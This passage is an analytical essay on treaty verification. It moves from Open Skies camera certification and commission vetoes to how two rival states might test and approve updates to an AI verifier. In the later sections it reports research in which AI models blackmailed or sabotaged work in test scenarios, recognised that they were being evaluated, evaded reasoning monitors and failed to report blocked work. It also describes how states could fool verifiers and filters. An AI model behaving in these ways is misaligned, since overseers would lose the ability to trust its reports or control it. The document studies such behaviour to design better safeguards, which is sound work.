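The experts banned cameras that scan the ground line by line. Some of these had a mode that nearly doubled the resolution, and the experts found no physical way to disable it that others could verify. They accepted other designs after testing them. For instance, Polish researchers tested whether an image stitched together from several smaller ones was sharper where the pieces overlapped. They found no difference after more than 2,000 measurements by almost 110 observers.

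Spitzer (2019), in *Cooperative transparency*, lists five steps for certifying a digital camera.

1. The owner makes its own test flights to find the altitudes at which each camera setup reaches the permitted resolution.
2. It gives the other states documents on the sensors, the processing software and the test results.
3. It demonstrates the certification procedures to them.
4. The states meet to resolve any remaining questions.
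5. They hold the certification event, where they confirm the altitudes.

At the event, visiting experts examine the aircraft on the ground, normally for no more than three eight-hour periods. The owner has to open panels so they can see the sensors. The aircraft then flies over targets made of black and white bars. The narrowest bars an analyst can tell apart in the image determine the image's resolution.

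The checks on software continued during each mission. Crews sealed the storage devices after the flight. Inspectors from both sides were present while technicians converted the raw data to a common format, copied the images and erased the rest, and the inspectors checked the copies and the erasure. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), inspections also covered the conversion software. These checks were easier because the treaty limited one property of the image, which everyone could measure.

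Under the annex on certification, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Open Skies Treaty*, a state that did not take part in a certification could not reject the joint report. The aircraft counted as certified unless the participants failed to agree on the report. In that case, it could not make observation flights until they had resolved the issue, so any state that sent experts had a veto.

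### Two American refusals

The United States used this veto twice against Russian aircraft. The first case began in September 2013, when 58 experts from 22 states attended the first certification of a digital camera. The United States did not sign the report for eight months. Spitzer attributes the delay to agencies in Washington that suspected the camera could gather too much information. Other officials argued that the 30-centimetre limit was the same whether the camera used film or a chip, and they eventually won.

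In 2016 Russia presented a digital camera on another type of aircraft. A US spokesperson said that technical, legal and policy experts would take part in a certification period of at least 120 days, according to UNIAN's *US to review compliance of Russia's new digital sensor*. The member states approved the camera that year.

The second refusal came in September 2018, after experts from 23 states spent ten days outside Moscow examining a new aircraft, the Tu-214. All but the Americans signed the report. The head of the US delegation cited only "direct instructions from Washington", according to a Russian official quoted in The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says* (2018). Steffan Watkins, a security analyst in Canada, said there was no technical reason to refuse, because the aircraft carried the same digital camera as its predecessor.

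A week later Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) notes that she did not explain why it had not done so earlier. The United States announced its approval the day after she spoke and gave it formally in the commission on 24 September.

A political motive seems likely. The United States was accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad, and Congress had just made funding for some of the commission's decisions on sensors depend on Russian compliance. But the refusal lasted only about two weeks. The United States had stood alone against 22 states, several of them allies, and had no technical objection. A government that refuses in a two-member commission does not face such pressure from its allies.

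### Quarrels from outside the treaty

The members had more trouble with disputes unrelated to cameras. In 2002, Turkey, which does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus, vetoed its application to join. From January 2011 Turkey also blocked any agenda that mentioned the application, while Greece insisted on including it. Turkey relied on the rule of consensus, and Greece on each member's right to put any issue on the agenda.

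Spitzer says the dispute paralysed the commission until July 2012. The commission still agreed in October 2011 on the next year's flights and on extending its existing rules on certification methods. But he expected the dispute to delay other decisions, including those needed for the sensors on Russia's new aircraft.

In 2018 a dispute between Georgia and Russia stopped every member's flights for the whole year. The commission had to agree each year on how many flights each state could make over each of the others. Georgia refused to support any distribution that included a Russian flight over its territory, and the members reached consensus only on 22 October, according to BITS (2018), a Berlin research centre.

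The Georgian explanation is more convincing than the one in the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), which attributes the delay to the American refusal to approve Russia's new cameras. The refusal came in September, but there had been no flights since January.

Here, a rule that kept the previous year's distribution of flights in force until the commission agreed on a new one would probably have allowed most flights to go ahead in 2018. Georgia had been refusing Russian flights since 2012, and the other members had kept flying.

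### What could a better rule have changed?

A commission with two members cannot decide by majority vote. If it does not require both sides' consent, one side decides, an outsider decides, or a result chosen in advance applies. The table compares the main options.

| Rule | Who gains by refusing | Have Washington and Moscow accepted it on strategic weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of every party | Whoever prefers the present situation | Yes, in all three commissions |
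| Tacit consent | A party willing to object openly | Yes, in START, and in New START for types of inspection aircraft |
| Delegation to technical experts | A government that can instruct its own experts | For advice and for details on site, as at Votkinsk, but not for final decisions |
| Deadline followed by a default | Whoever prefers the default | In narrow cases, such as START's default dimensions for one missile stage |
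| Referral to a third party | The side likely to lose, if it can block the referral | Not in any of the three treaties |

Tacit consent helps when a state is absent or slow to respond. The Open Skies Treaty used it for lists of up to 400 people who could take part in flights. A state accepted everyone on a list unless it objected within 30 days. But a government that wants to block something only has to object in writing. Delegation to experts has a similar weakness, because the experts work for governments. The American experts outside Moscow in 2018 could hardly have signed the report against their instructions.

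A true default is stronger, because it applies even when a party objects. Negotiators would have to choose it carefully, because a new device's owner has a reason to stall if the device counts as approved when time runs out, and the other side has a reason to stall if it counts as rejected. A decision that expires can also leave a gap. Germany fitted thermal cameras to its new Open Skies aircraft but could not get them certified until the members agreed on a new procedure, because the commission's earlier decision on thermal sensors had lapsed.

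Referring disputes to a third party would be the largest change. The UN Security Council would be of little use, since the United States and Russia can each veto its decisions. A panel of outside experts that could only publish findings might be more acceptable, but it would need access to weapons and data that both governments keep secret.

Faulty design explains the smaller failures better than the larger ones. The quarrel over converted launchers is probably the best case for a different rule. Under New START, the United States could stop counting a launcher while Russia was still unconvinced by the conversion. If the launcher had continued to count until Russia confirmed the result, the United States would have had a strong reason to offer a more convincing method. But Russia would have gained by withholding confirmation, so this default would also have needed an objective test, like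 the SCC's old rule on restoration time.

In the Krasnoyarsk case, the parties could have set a deadline for evidence. For instance, a large radar might have counted as an early-warning radar unless its owner showed within a year that it was for tracking satellites. This would have given the United States a clear legal result several years sooner and made the Soviet denials less useful, but it would not by itself have removed the radar.

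No SCC decision rule could have saved the 1997 missile defence agreements, because they stalled over domestic approval after the delegations had finished the texts.

Better defaults could also have given New START's routine business some protection. If the protocol had required the parties to exchange telemetry on one launch a year unless the delegations agreed otherwise, that duty would have continued after the commission stopped meeting. But in 2023 Russia also stopped sending data that the treaty required regardless of any yearly decision, so it would probably have withheld the telemetry too.

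The same applies to Russia's refusal to meet. The protocol already set a 45-day limit for holding a session, and the treaty gave the United States the right to inspect. A stricter rule might have put Russia in breach sooner and more clearly, which could have mattered to other governments, but Russia could still have kept inspectors off its bases. A government can also leave a treaty, as the United States did with Open Skies in November 2020 and Russia did a year later.

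## What evidence could show that an update to an AI verifier is acceptable?

Members of the Open Skies Treaty could judge a new camera by a single property, the resolution of its images. A commission reviewing an update to an AI verifier would have no such measure and would have to predict how the changed system would behave in untested situations, including some that a cheating state might design to deceive it.

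### What an AI verifier might do

In the simplest proposals, AI reviews more material than human inspectors could. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that a trusted model could search security video from data centres for violations. It also proposes that AI systems involved in designing chips or developing algorithms keep logs for a verifier to read.

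An AI verifier could also compare a state's declarations with sensor data. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that the International Atomic Energy Agency already checks states' reports of their nuclear activities against satellite images. They expect machine learning to help find undeclared data centres in such images.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to keep a condensed record of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator could later show that its declared work accounted for the traffic. This method does not determine whether the agreement allows the declared work. An AI verifier might check that if the operator did not want foreign inspectors reading its code.

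The most ambitious proposal is a system that examines secrets and reports only a verdict. Scher and Thiergart imagine an "Evaluations Bot" that rival states would build together. It would have full access to one state's model and run experiments on it, and the other state would learn only the result. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the parties agree on a model, its instructions, the inputs it will accept and the answers it may give. In one example, a regulator and a company choose a model that reads the company's code and can answer only yes or no to whether the company mishandles private data. The model keeps no memory of what it has read.

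In a nuclear treaty, such a system might inspect an uncovered missile and report only whether it carried more reentry vehicles than its owner had declared. This could have prevented much of the two sides' argument over the Trident's cover, if both had trusted the system. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, also argues that new tools could make agreements on AI credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

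In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compare an AI auditor with a fixed program and a human expert. A fixed program does only what its programmers foresaw. A human expert can design new tests during the audit but remembers any secrets afterwards. An AI auditor could also design new tests and then have its memory wiped, but Baker and colleagues consider it unclear when AI systems will be reliable enough.

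As of December 2026, no treaty is known to use an AI verifier. The closest thing is a laboratory prototype described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026). It runs a language model inside a protected part of a computer, where the model can answer questions about a confidential document without revealing the passages its owner wants to hide. Duddu and He designed it for uses such as medical notes and bank records, not arms control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still treats international AI agreements as a future possibility, and suggests using chip export controls to test methods that such agreements might need.

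*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection of data centres as already practical, but cites an assessment that the most demanding kind of AI audit, meant to catch active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

How much evidence an update needs depends on the system's role. A Georgetown Security Studies Review article on the Biological Weapons Convention argues that AI should support people in treaty consultations and not become an "automated arbiter". Human analysts can catch many of the mistakes of an AI verifier that only ranks satellite images for them. The commission would need much stronger evidence before approving a change to a verifier that alone sees a secret and reports yes or no, because hardly anyone could catch its mistakes.

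### Why a model is harder to check than a detector

Inspectors who saw a neutron detector count correctly beside a known source had good reason, based on physics, to expect it to count correctly beside a missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a neural network do, but they cannot yet offer evidence that all AI experts would accept.

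A model's good performance on one case is weaker evidence about how it will perform on the next. Training can adjust many weights at once, so an update meant to teach the system about a new missile may also change how it responds to old ones. Even a detail that should not matter can change the result. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

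A model's abilities can also be uneven. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check solutions to a colouring puzzle on a thousand random networks. A valid solution gives every point one of three colours, with no two connected points sharing a colour. The model judged only 35 percent of the solutions correctly and recognised 14 percent of the valid ones. Yet it wrote correct code for the same check more often than it answered correctly itself.

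Models have improved enormously since then, but this still suggests that a commission's work would be easier if the parties used a model only for images and loosely structured text. Ordinary software that both sides can read can handle exact tasks, such as checking whether two databases list the same number of launchers, so a smaller part of the system would need this difficult kind of approval.

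### Is it the approved file, and how did it come about?

The commission would first want proof that the installed system was the one it had approved. A hash could help show this. It is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one digit of the file almost certainly produces a different hash. Duddu and He describe how an inspector can check a hash remotely.

1. The inspector sends the computer a new random number.
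2. The protected part of the chip computes a hash of the program it is running.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number together, using a secret key built into the hardware.
4. The inspector verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer. The hash would have to cover the weights, the software, the instructions and the alarm threshold, because changing any of these could change the verdict.

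This check assumes that both sides trust the chipmaker. Duddu and He name Intel and Nvidia as examples, but both are American companies, so Moscow or Beijing might well object. Duddu and He also leave out attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded state with physical access to them. According to a forum post, *If you can't trust then verify*, decades of arms control talks never produced a chip design that Washington and Moscow both trusted, although each was willing to trust its own.

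If the input is not secret, as with commercial satellite images, each state can run the approved file on its own computers, and the two can compare verdicts. Different chips may round numbers slightly differently, so the parties would need a rule for scores very close to the threshold. But if the input is one side's secret, they still need a machine they both trust.

A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the commission approved. If the commission approves a bad update, that update will pass this check every time. A hash also doesn't show whether a change is small or large. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose secure records of a model's successive versions, which could show that a new version differs from an approved one by only a few changes. These records would help reviewers decide where to look, though a small change in the weights can still make a large difference in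 a particular case.

A reproducible record of training would give the commission more to examine. The state proposing the update would hand over the data, code, settings and copies of the model saved at intervals. The other state could start from one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. If one stretch out of 100 had been falsified and the other state repeated ten at random, it would have only a 10 percent chance of repeating the false one. But many updates would probably be small enough to repeat in full.

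The two sides would have to make the training repeatable, since computers working in parallel can produce slightly different results from the same instructions. If the training data included secret pictures of bases, they would also need a computer that both sides trusted. Even an accurate record of the training would not guarantee a good result, because the data can contain flaws that reviewers miss.

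### Tests on secret cases

The training record cannot show for certain how the system will behave, so the commission would also want to test it. The proposer should not know the test cases in advance, or it could tailor the update to them. Each state could prepare its own set of images, showing launchers it had photographed or hidden itself and harmless objects that resemble launchers.

*TRUCE* (2024) describes a way to run such tests when both the model and the questions are secret. One party encrypts the model and the other encrypts the questions, so that only a protected computing environment can open them. For an AI verifier, the environment could release only the totals, and neither party would see what the other had encrypted.

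If the test cases are secret, a state that wanted to block an update could label them wrongly or include some that no system could solve. It could also claim after a good result that it had meant to use harder cases. Both states could deposit hashes of their test sets before the test to prevent later substitutions. They could then open a sample of the cases, particularly those the system got wrong, and check the labels together. The opened cases would no longer be secret, so each side would need new ones for the next update.

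### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the system has an unknown miss rate *p*, the share of real violations it fails to detect. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For a small *p*, the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a miss, the commission could say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate was at most about 1 percent. To support a limit of 0.1 percent, it would need 3,000 tests without a miss, and a single miss would weaken the result considerably.

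| Tests containing a violation | Misses | Upper bound on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% |

These numbers are hard to reach because each test must contain a violation. Real violations are rare, so the states would have to stage or simulate most of them, and a simulated launcher may be easier to recognise than a real one under camouflage. The tests must also be independent, so 3,000 photographs of the same 30 launchers provide much less evidence than photographs of 3,000 different launchers.

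The same formula applies to false alarms, which are much easier to measure because the tests need only harmless cases. If the system examined 10,000 harmless images a day, even a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would give the two governments about ten unfounded accusations to discuss daily.

### When the other side chooses the cases

The bound applies only if the system's future cases resemble the test cases, and a state trying to hide a launcher has a strong incentive to make them differ.

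The updated system might miss any launcher under a particular kind of netting, which appears in one of every 100,000 relevant images. A test on 3,000 random images would have only a 3 percent chance of including at least one with the netting, so the update would probably pass with a perfect score. But a state that knew about the weakness could put the netting over all its hidden launchers, and the system would then miss every one. The claim that the miss rate is below 0.1 percent would still be true for random images, but it would not apply to images of this state's hidden launchers.

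Under New START, the host had to prepare its missiles before the inspectors picked one. With an AI verifier, the host can study the verifier before deciding what to show it. If the host has a copy of the verifier, it can test thousands of disguises on its own computers without anyone noticing. Shumailov and colleagues raise this objection to using models with public weights.

Each state wants a copy of the update to check for tampering, but a copy also lets the other state practise cheating. The host that could buy the inspectors' seals in 2012 had a similar advantage, though testing a disguise against software is probably easier than repairing a broken seal. For verification methods in general, Baker and colleagues suggest opening some details to public scrutiny and keeping others confidential. For an AI verifier, both states might inspect the main model while each keeps its own satellites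 and analysts as a separate check that the other cannot rehearse against.

The same problem weakens an argument for tolerating misses. Scher and Thiergart discuss a filter that would monitor the questions people ask a powerful model and flag forbidden uses. They think the filter could miss many forbidden uses and still be useful, since a serious violation would probably require many questions. If the filter missed 90 percent and a violation took 50 questions, the chance of missing all 50 would be about 0.5 percent. But this assumes that the misses are independent, and a state that had found a wording the filter never caught could use it for all 50 questions.

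A commission could partly make up for this by having hostile experts search for failures, as well as testing on random cases. Each state's specialists would get a fixed period and a fixed amount of computing power to try to fool the new version. If they failed, the result couldn't be converted into a miss rate, but it would be better evidence about a determined cheater than another thousand random images. The test would also depend on the specialists reporting what they found, and a state might prefer to keep a useful weakness to itself, which is one reason to have both sides search.

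### Running the old and new versions together

Side-by-side tests check only whether the update has made anything worse. AI companies already make such comparisons. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

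That fault would be particularly dangerous in an AI verifier. If the system could not open a log and did not flag the failure, it might report that it had found no violation, which would reassure the inspectors. An overall score would hardly reveal the problem if most logs opened normally.

As a made-up example closer to arms control, suppose that both versions examine 1,000 images containing launchers and disagree on twelve. The new version finds nine launchers that the old one missed, and misses three that the old one found. The net gain of six is fairly weak evidence of improvement, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 15 percent of the time if the two versions were equally good.

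The commission should also look at the three new misses individually. If they have nothing in common, the update is probably still worthwhile. But if all three launchers stood in deep snow, and only one state has its bases in the far north, the update gives that state an advantage. Twelve images are few enough for experts from both sides to go through together.

The two versions could also run together on current data, with only the old version's verdicts counting. This would expose the update to conditions the test designers had not thought of. But nobody would know the right answers in advance, and comparing the two versions would not reveal errors they both made.

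### What tests can miss

Recent work by AI companies gives further reasons not to rely heavily on test scores. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged work in fictional dilemmas. To fix this, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in situations similar to the test, but the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the examples also included good ethical reasoning, and to about 1 percent with more such data.

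But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. The researchers call it risky because it makes problems harder to detect without removing most of them. They got better results by training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This produced the same improvement on the original test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in a broader assessment.

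A state repairing an AI verifier could easily make the first mistake in good faith. If the system had missed 20 launchers in a forest, the obvious repair would be to train it on many more pictures of launchers in forests. The new version might then pass a forest test but be no better at finding launchers in a railway yard. So the commission would need test cases that differed from the reported failures and that the proposer had not seen.

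A capable model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its new models, describes more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (both findings are quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the report, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In September, OpenAI had added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

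This worry applies mainly to AI verifiers built on general-purpose models, such as an auditor that reads code and plans its own experiments. A small program that only classifies satellite images is very unlikely to be able to recognize that it is being tested. But its test results can still be misleading if the test images differ from the real ones, for instance by being sharper.

In either case, it would help to mix test cases into the system's ordinary work so that they look like its other inputs. Each state might occasionally hide one of its own launchers as an exercise, after giving the other side an encrypted record of the place and date. The state would have to open the record within, say, a month, whether or not the system had found the launcher. Without that deadline, a state could file a record for a real violation and open it only if the system detected the launcher, claiming the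 violation was an exercise.

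## How might a commission approve updates to an AI verifier?

After two rival states have tested an update to an AI verifier, someone must decide whether to install it. No treaty has yet had to settle who decides, but a few proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover how the parties to an AI agreement would revise their verification methods.

### What recent proposals contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban the largest training runs and put nearly all AI chips in monitored data centres. An Executive Council, at first made up of only those two states, would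 decide by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would choose and update the verification methods, and either government could veto its actions.

Under the consensus rule in New START's commission, a proposal failed if one side did nothing. The draft instead gives governments a veto, so a change by the technical body would apparently go ahead unless a government acted to stop it. This is close to START's tacit consent, except that the draft sets no deadline for the veto, so a government could presumably reject a method months after inspectors had started using it.

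The draft also lets the director-general immediately change the limit on computing power used in training, the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring, or the boundary of forbidden research, if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The nuclear treaties did the reverse, making limits harder to change than procedures. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for making limits easy to change, because computing power is only a proxy for danger. They cite a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

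The fast track does not cover verification methods, which is an odd omission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of computing at which a policy stops working. An AI verifier could reach such a point if it were not updated. On the threefold estimate, a version frozen for a year would be looking for clusters three times as large as those that mattered by then.

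*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor attached to each AI chip that would check or enforce agreed rules about the chip's use. The processor would accept new software only if every approver, probably a major state or bloc, had signed it cryptographically. Each version would expire after, say, three months, so that nobody could keep using an old one. If the approvers could not agree on a new version, a majority could extend the current one.

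Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that requiring unanimity has a drawback, because the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can become. In a commission of two, the AI verifier would be no stricter than the more lenient government wanted.

A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), suggests requiring more signatures for larger changes. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while adjusting a parameter within a set range might take fewer. An update could also change the rules for approving later updates, a power much like the one critics of New START's commission objected to in 2010.

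Other work addresses the question indirectly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a technical body staffed by certain member states. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how the parties might relax an agreement's limits over time, and recommends giving a new organisation a fixed period to work out the conditions. These proposals mostly cover who would decide, and much less how two governments that distrust each other would examine a new version before deciding.

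### Four grades of update

The nuclear record can fill part of that gap. The procedure below is an illustration that no government has proposed, and any figures without a named source are invented. It assumes two states, one shared AI verifier and a commission like New START's.

New START sorted inspectors' replacement equipment by how much it differed from the original. The scheme below sorts updates to an AI verifier the same way, with one more grade at the top.

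| Grade | Who decides | Example | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine | The proposing state, within limits agreed in advance; it reports each change | Retraining on fresh readings from chips the verifier already knows | Identical replacement items under New START |
| 2. Notified | The other state, which has 30 days to consent or to refuse with reasons | Software for a new model of camera | Sealing equipment, 2012 |
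| 3. Signed | Both commissioners | Teaching the verifier a new type of chip | American radiation detectors, 2017 |
| 4. Amendment | Both governments, through ratification | Using the verifier to check a limit that the treaty does not contain | The cut to one missile defence site, 1974 |

For the second grade, the scheme copies the rule the Bilateral Consultative Commission adopted for sealing equipment, under which silence does not count as consent. That seems right for software that will check both states' compliance.

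The two sides will sometimes disagree about an update's grade, a question New START's annex left open. Here, either state could raise an update one grade by giving written reasons, but neither could lower it alone. A state could abuse this rule to cause delay, but without it the proposer could label a major change as routine, which is worse.

A proposer could also divide a major change into small ones. If each monthly update may alter up to 0.5 percent of the verdicts on a fixed set of test cases, a year of updates could alter 6 percent without either side's signature. The commission should therefore compare each routine update with the last version that both sides signed, not the previous month's version. Finke expects a similar problem with conditions for relaxing an AI agreement, because companies with money at stake would work hard to satisfy a condition regardless of its purpose.

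Changes to the approval rules themselves belong in the third or fourth grade, even when they take only one line of code.

### How medical regulators approve changes in advance

Medicine has a working example of the first grade. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. It issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a further version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

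When the FDA authorises the device, it also authorises the changes in the plan, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) adds that the guidance covers when a modification still needs a new application and includes a flowchart for deciding. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact.

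A plan for an AI verifier could have the same parts. The modification might be monthly retraining on new readings from known types of chip. Under the method, the training code would stay fixed, each state would label half of the data, and the new version would have to pass a standing set of joint tests. The impact assessment would list what could go wrong, such as a drop in accuracy at one state's older data centres, and how the other state would detect it. An update that failed any test would move up a grade.

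The draft AI treaty uses a small version of this idea for a different purpose. Before a monitored training run, the technical body would approve a set of small modifications that the developer could make during the run, and the developer would report each modification when making it.

The medical comparison is limited because the FDA has authority over manufacturers, whereas neither state in a commission has authority over the other. The FDA's guidance is also not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, but a plan between rival states would have to be. Most importantly, a state might try to deceive the verifier, while patients don't try to deceive a scanner. A routine update that is harmless in a hospital could help a state that knew what the retrained verifier would miss, so the permitted changes would have to be narrower.

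### Who gets accused?

A change to the decision threshold is hard to grade. Suppose the verifier gives each data centre a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm at 0.80. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 changes only one number. But if State A runs many scientific computing centres whose readings resemble those from AI training, its alarms might rise from four a year to twenty, while State B's rise from three to five. State A would then have to explain itself much more often, even though the treaty had not changed.

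A threshold is also the kind of parameter for which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring fewer signatures. That may suit a large group of approvers who bear the consequences about equally. But when the approvers are two rivals, a new threshold belongs in the third grade.

A change to the alarm threshold could also fall in the fourth grade. If an alarm automatically obliges a state to admit inspectors, lowering the threshold increases the number of inspections, which New START's negotiators fixed in the treaty itself. A yearly cap on these inspections would keep threshold changes in the third grade, because they would then affect only where inspectors went.

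However, a retrained version may give higher scores to everything, so that an alarm threshold of 0.80 flags more data centres than it did before. The commission would do better to set limits on how often the verifier raises alarms. For example, each version might have to raise alarms on between 2 and 3 percent of an agreed set of harmless cases from each state. An update outside that range would need both signatures, whether or not the threshold had changed.

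### One update from start to finish

Suppose that sensors at each declared data centre record power use, heat and network traffic, as the draft treaty suggests. The verifier uses these measurements to classify whether the chips are training a new AI model or running an existing one. A company in State A then starts selling a chip that uses much less power. The verifier has never processed measurements from this kind of chip, so it keeps raising false alarms. State A proposes an update to stop the alarms, but State B suspects that the update will also hide real training.

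The chip meets the treaty's definition of an AI chip, so the update belongs in the third grade.

1. **Proposal, day 0.** State A sends the new version, its training data and code, a hash of the whole package, and a statement of what the update should and should not change.
2. **Examination, days 1 to 30.** Engineers from both states repeat the training. State A also demonstrates the chip: State B picks a hundred at random from an ordinary shipment and chooses the jobs they run, while the sensors record the results.
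3. **Joint tests, days 31 to 60.** Each state brings secret cases. The new version has to do about as well as the old one on familiar chips and meet an agreed standard on the new type.
4. **Decision, by day 70.** The commissioners sign an agreement that contains the hash, the test results and the objections that could end the trial.
5. **Installation, days 71 to 75.** Technicians from both states break the old seals together, check the hash, load the new version and apply new seals. The old version stays on the machine.
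6. **Trial, days 76 to 135.** Both versions read the same measurements. For familiar chips, only the old version's verdicts count. For the new chip, neither version's verdicts count yet, so human inspectors visit the data centres that use it.
7. **Takeover, day 136.** The new version takes over unless one state has raised an objection of a kind listed in the agreement.

The demonstration probably matters most to State B, because all the evidence about the new chip would otherwise come from State A. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from measurements such as power use. They are more hopeful if inspectors can temporarily see the code, because the inspectors would then have correctly labelled examples. State B supplies the jobs in the demonstration, so it gets such examples without seeing any of State A's commercial code.

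State A could still cheat by later updating the chips' software to change how they use power. The trial gives some protection because inspectors can compare readings from working data centres with those from the demonstration.

The last clause is modeled on the trial of the SS-25 cover procedure, in which only certain objections counted. Without a list of valid objections, a government that regretted signing could use the trial to back out.

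For 90 days after the new version takes over, either state could demand a rollback to the old one by producing a case that the new version had judged wrongly. Technicians from both states would have to be present for the rollback. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could prove it has installed the latest version and then secretly restore one whose weaknesses it knows. If the machines prevent any rollback, a state could instead delay its own installation until the others have finished, and be the only one still able to break the new rules. Sealed machines and a common installation date would address most of these risks.

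A rollback would not solve the original problem, because the old version could not handle the new chip. The inspectors would have to go back to those data centres.

### Six updates at a time

The timetable above takes about four and a half months, which is quick by the standards of the nuclear commissions but slow compared with progress in AI. If the threefold estimate holds, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall by about a third in that time.

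Approval would be much slower if the commissioners could sign only at regular sessions. With two sessions a year, an update finished at a random time would wait three months on average, and the commission would face six monthly updates at each session. Monthly updates would total 180 over fifteen years, compared with the eight numbered agreements that New START's commission signed.

Batches also make testing harder. If the six updates are independent, the delegations could accept or reject each one, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible versions of the verifier, and they would learn only a little about the others from testing one. If each update builds on the one before, only seven versions are possible, but rejecting the first update means that engineers have to redo the other five. The delegations could test all six as a package, but then rejecting one bad update would mean rejecting five good ones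 too.

The START commission handled large batches of nearly identical boundary changes. Routine updates under an approved plan could also be handled in batches, or could bypass the session entirely. If nine of a year's twelve updates were routine and two needed only notification, the commissioners would have one left to sign.

Commissioners should also be able to sign approvals between sessions, and a joint technical group should work all year. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each version of the verifier expire after three months, which would fall between two sessions. They think the earliest versions might need to expire after only a month so that engineers can fix faults quickly.

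### Who gains from refusing?

The table compares five defaults for an AI verifier when the commission is deadlocked.

| If the two sides cannot agree | Who gains from refusing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The old version stays in force | A state that knows how to fool it, or whose new equipment it cannot judge | The verifier goes stale |
| The verifier's authority lapses | A state that wants less monitoring | Nothing replaces it |
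| Human inspectors take over | A state that wants its own people inside the other's sites | Cost, and exposure of secrets |
| A third party decides | The state that expects to win | The third party needs secret information |
| The chips shut down | A state with fewer chips, or with a way around the shutdown | Enormous economic damage |

Keeping the old version may be the most dangerous choice, even though it sounds cautious. A state that wants the verifier to become outdated can ask for more tests, raise an update by a grade, or give poor reasons for a refusal, all without breaking any rule. Meanwhile, its engineers can buy equipment that the old version cannot assess.

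In a larger group, letting a majority extend the old version is a reasonable compromise. This doesn't work with two members, because a majority requires both of them. If either state can extend the old version alone, a state that wants to keep an outdated verifier will always do so. If both must sign, either state can pressure the other by refusing to sign and letting the version expire.

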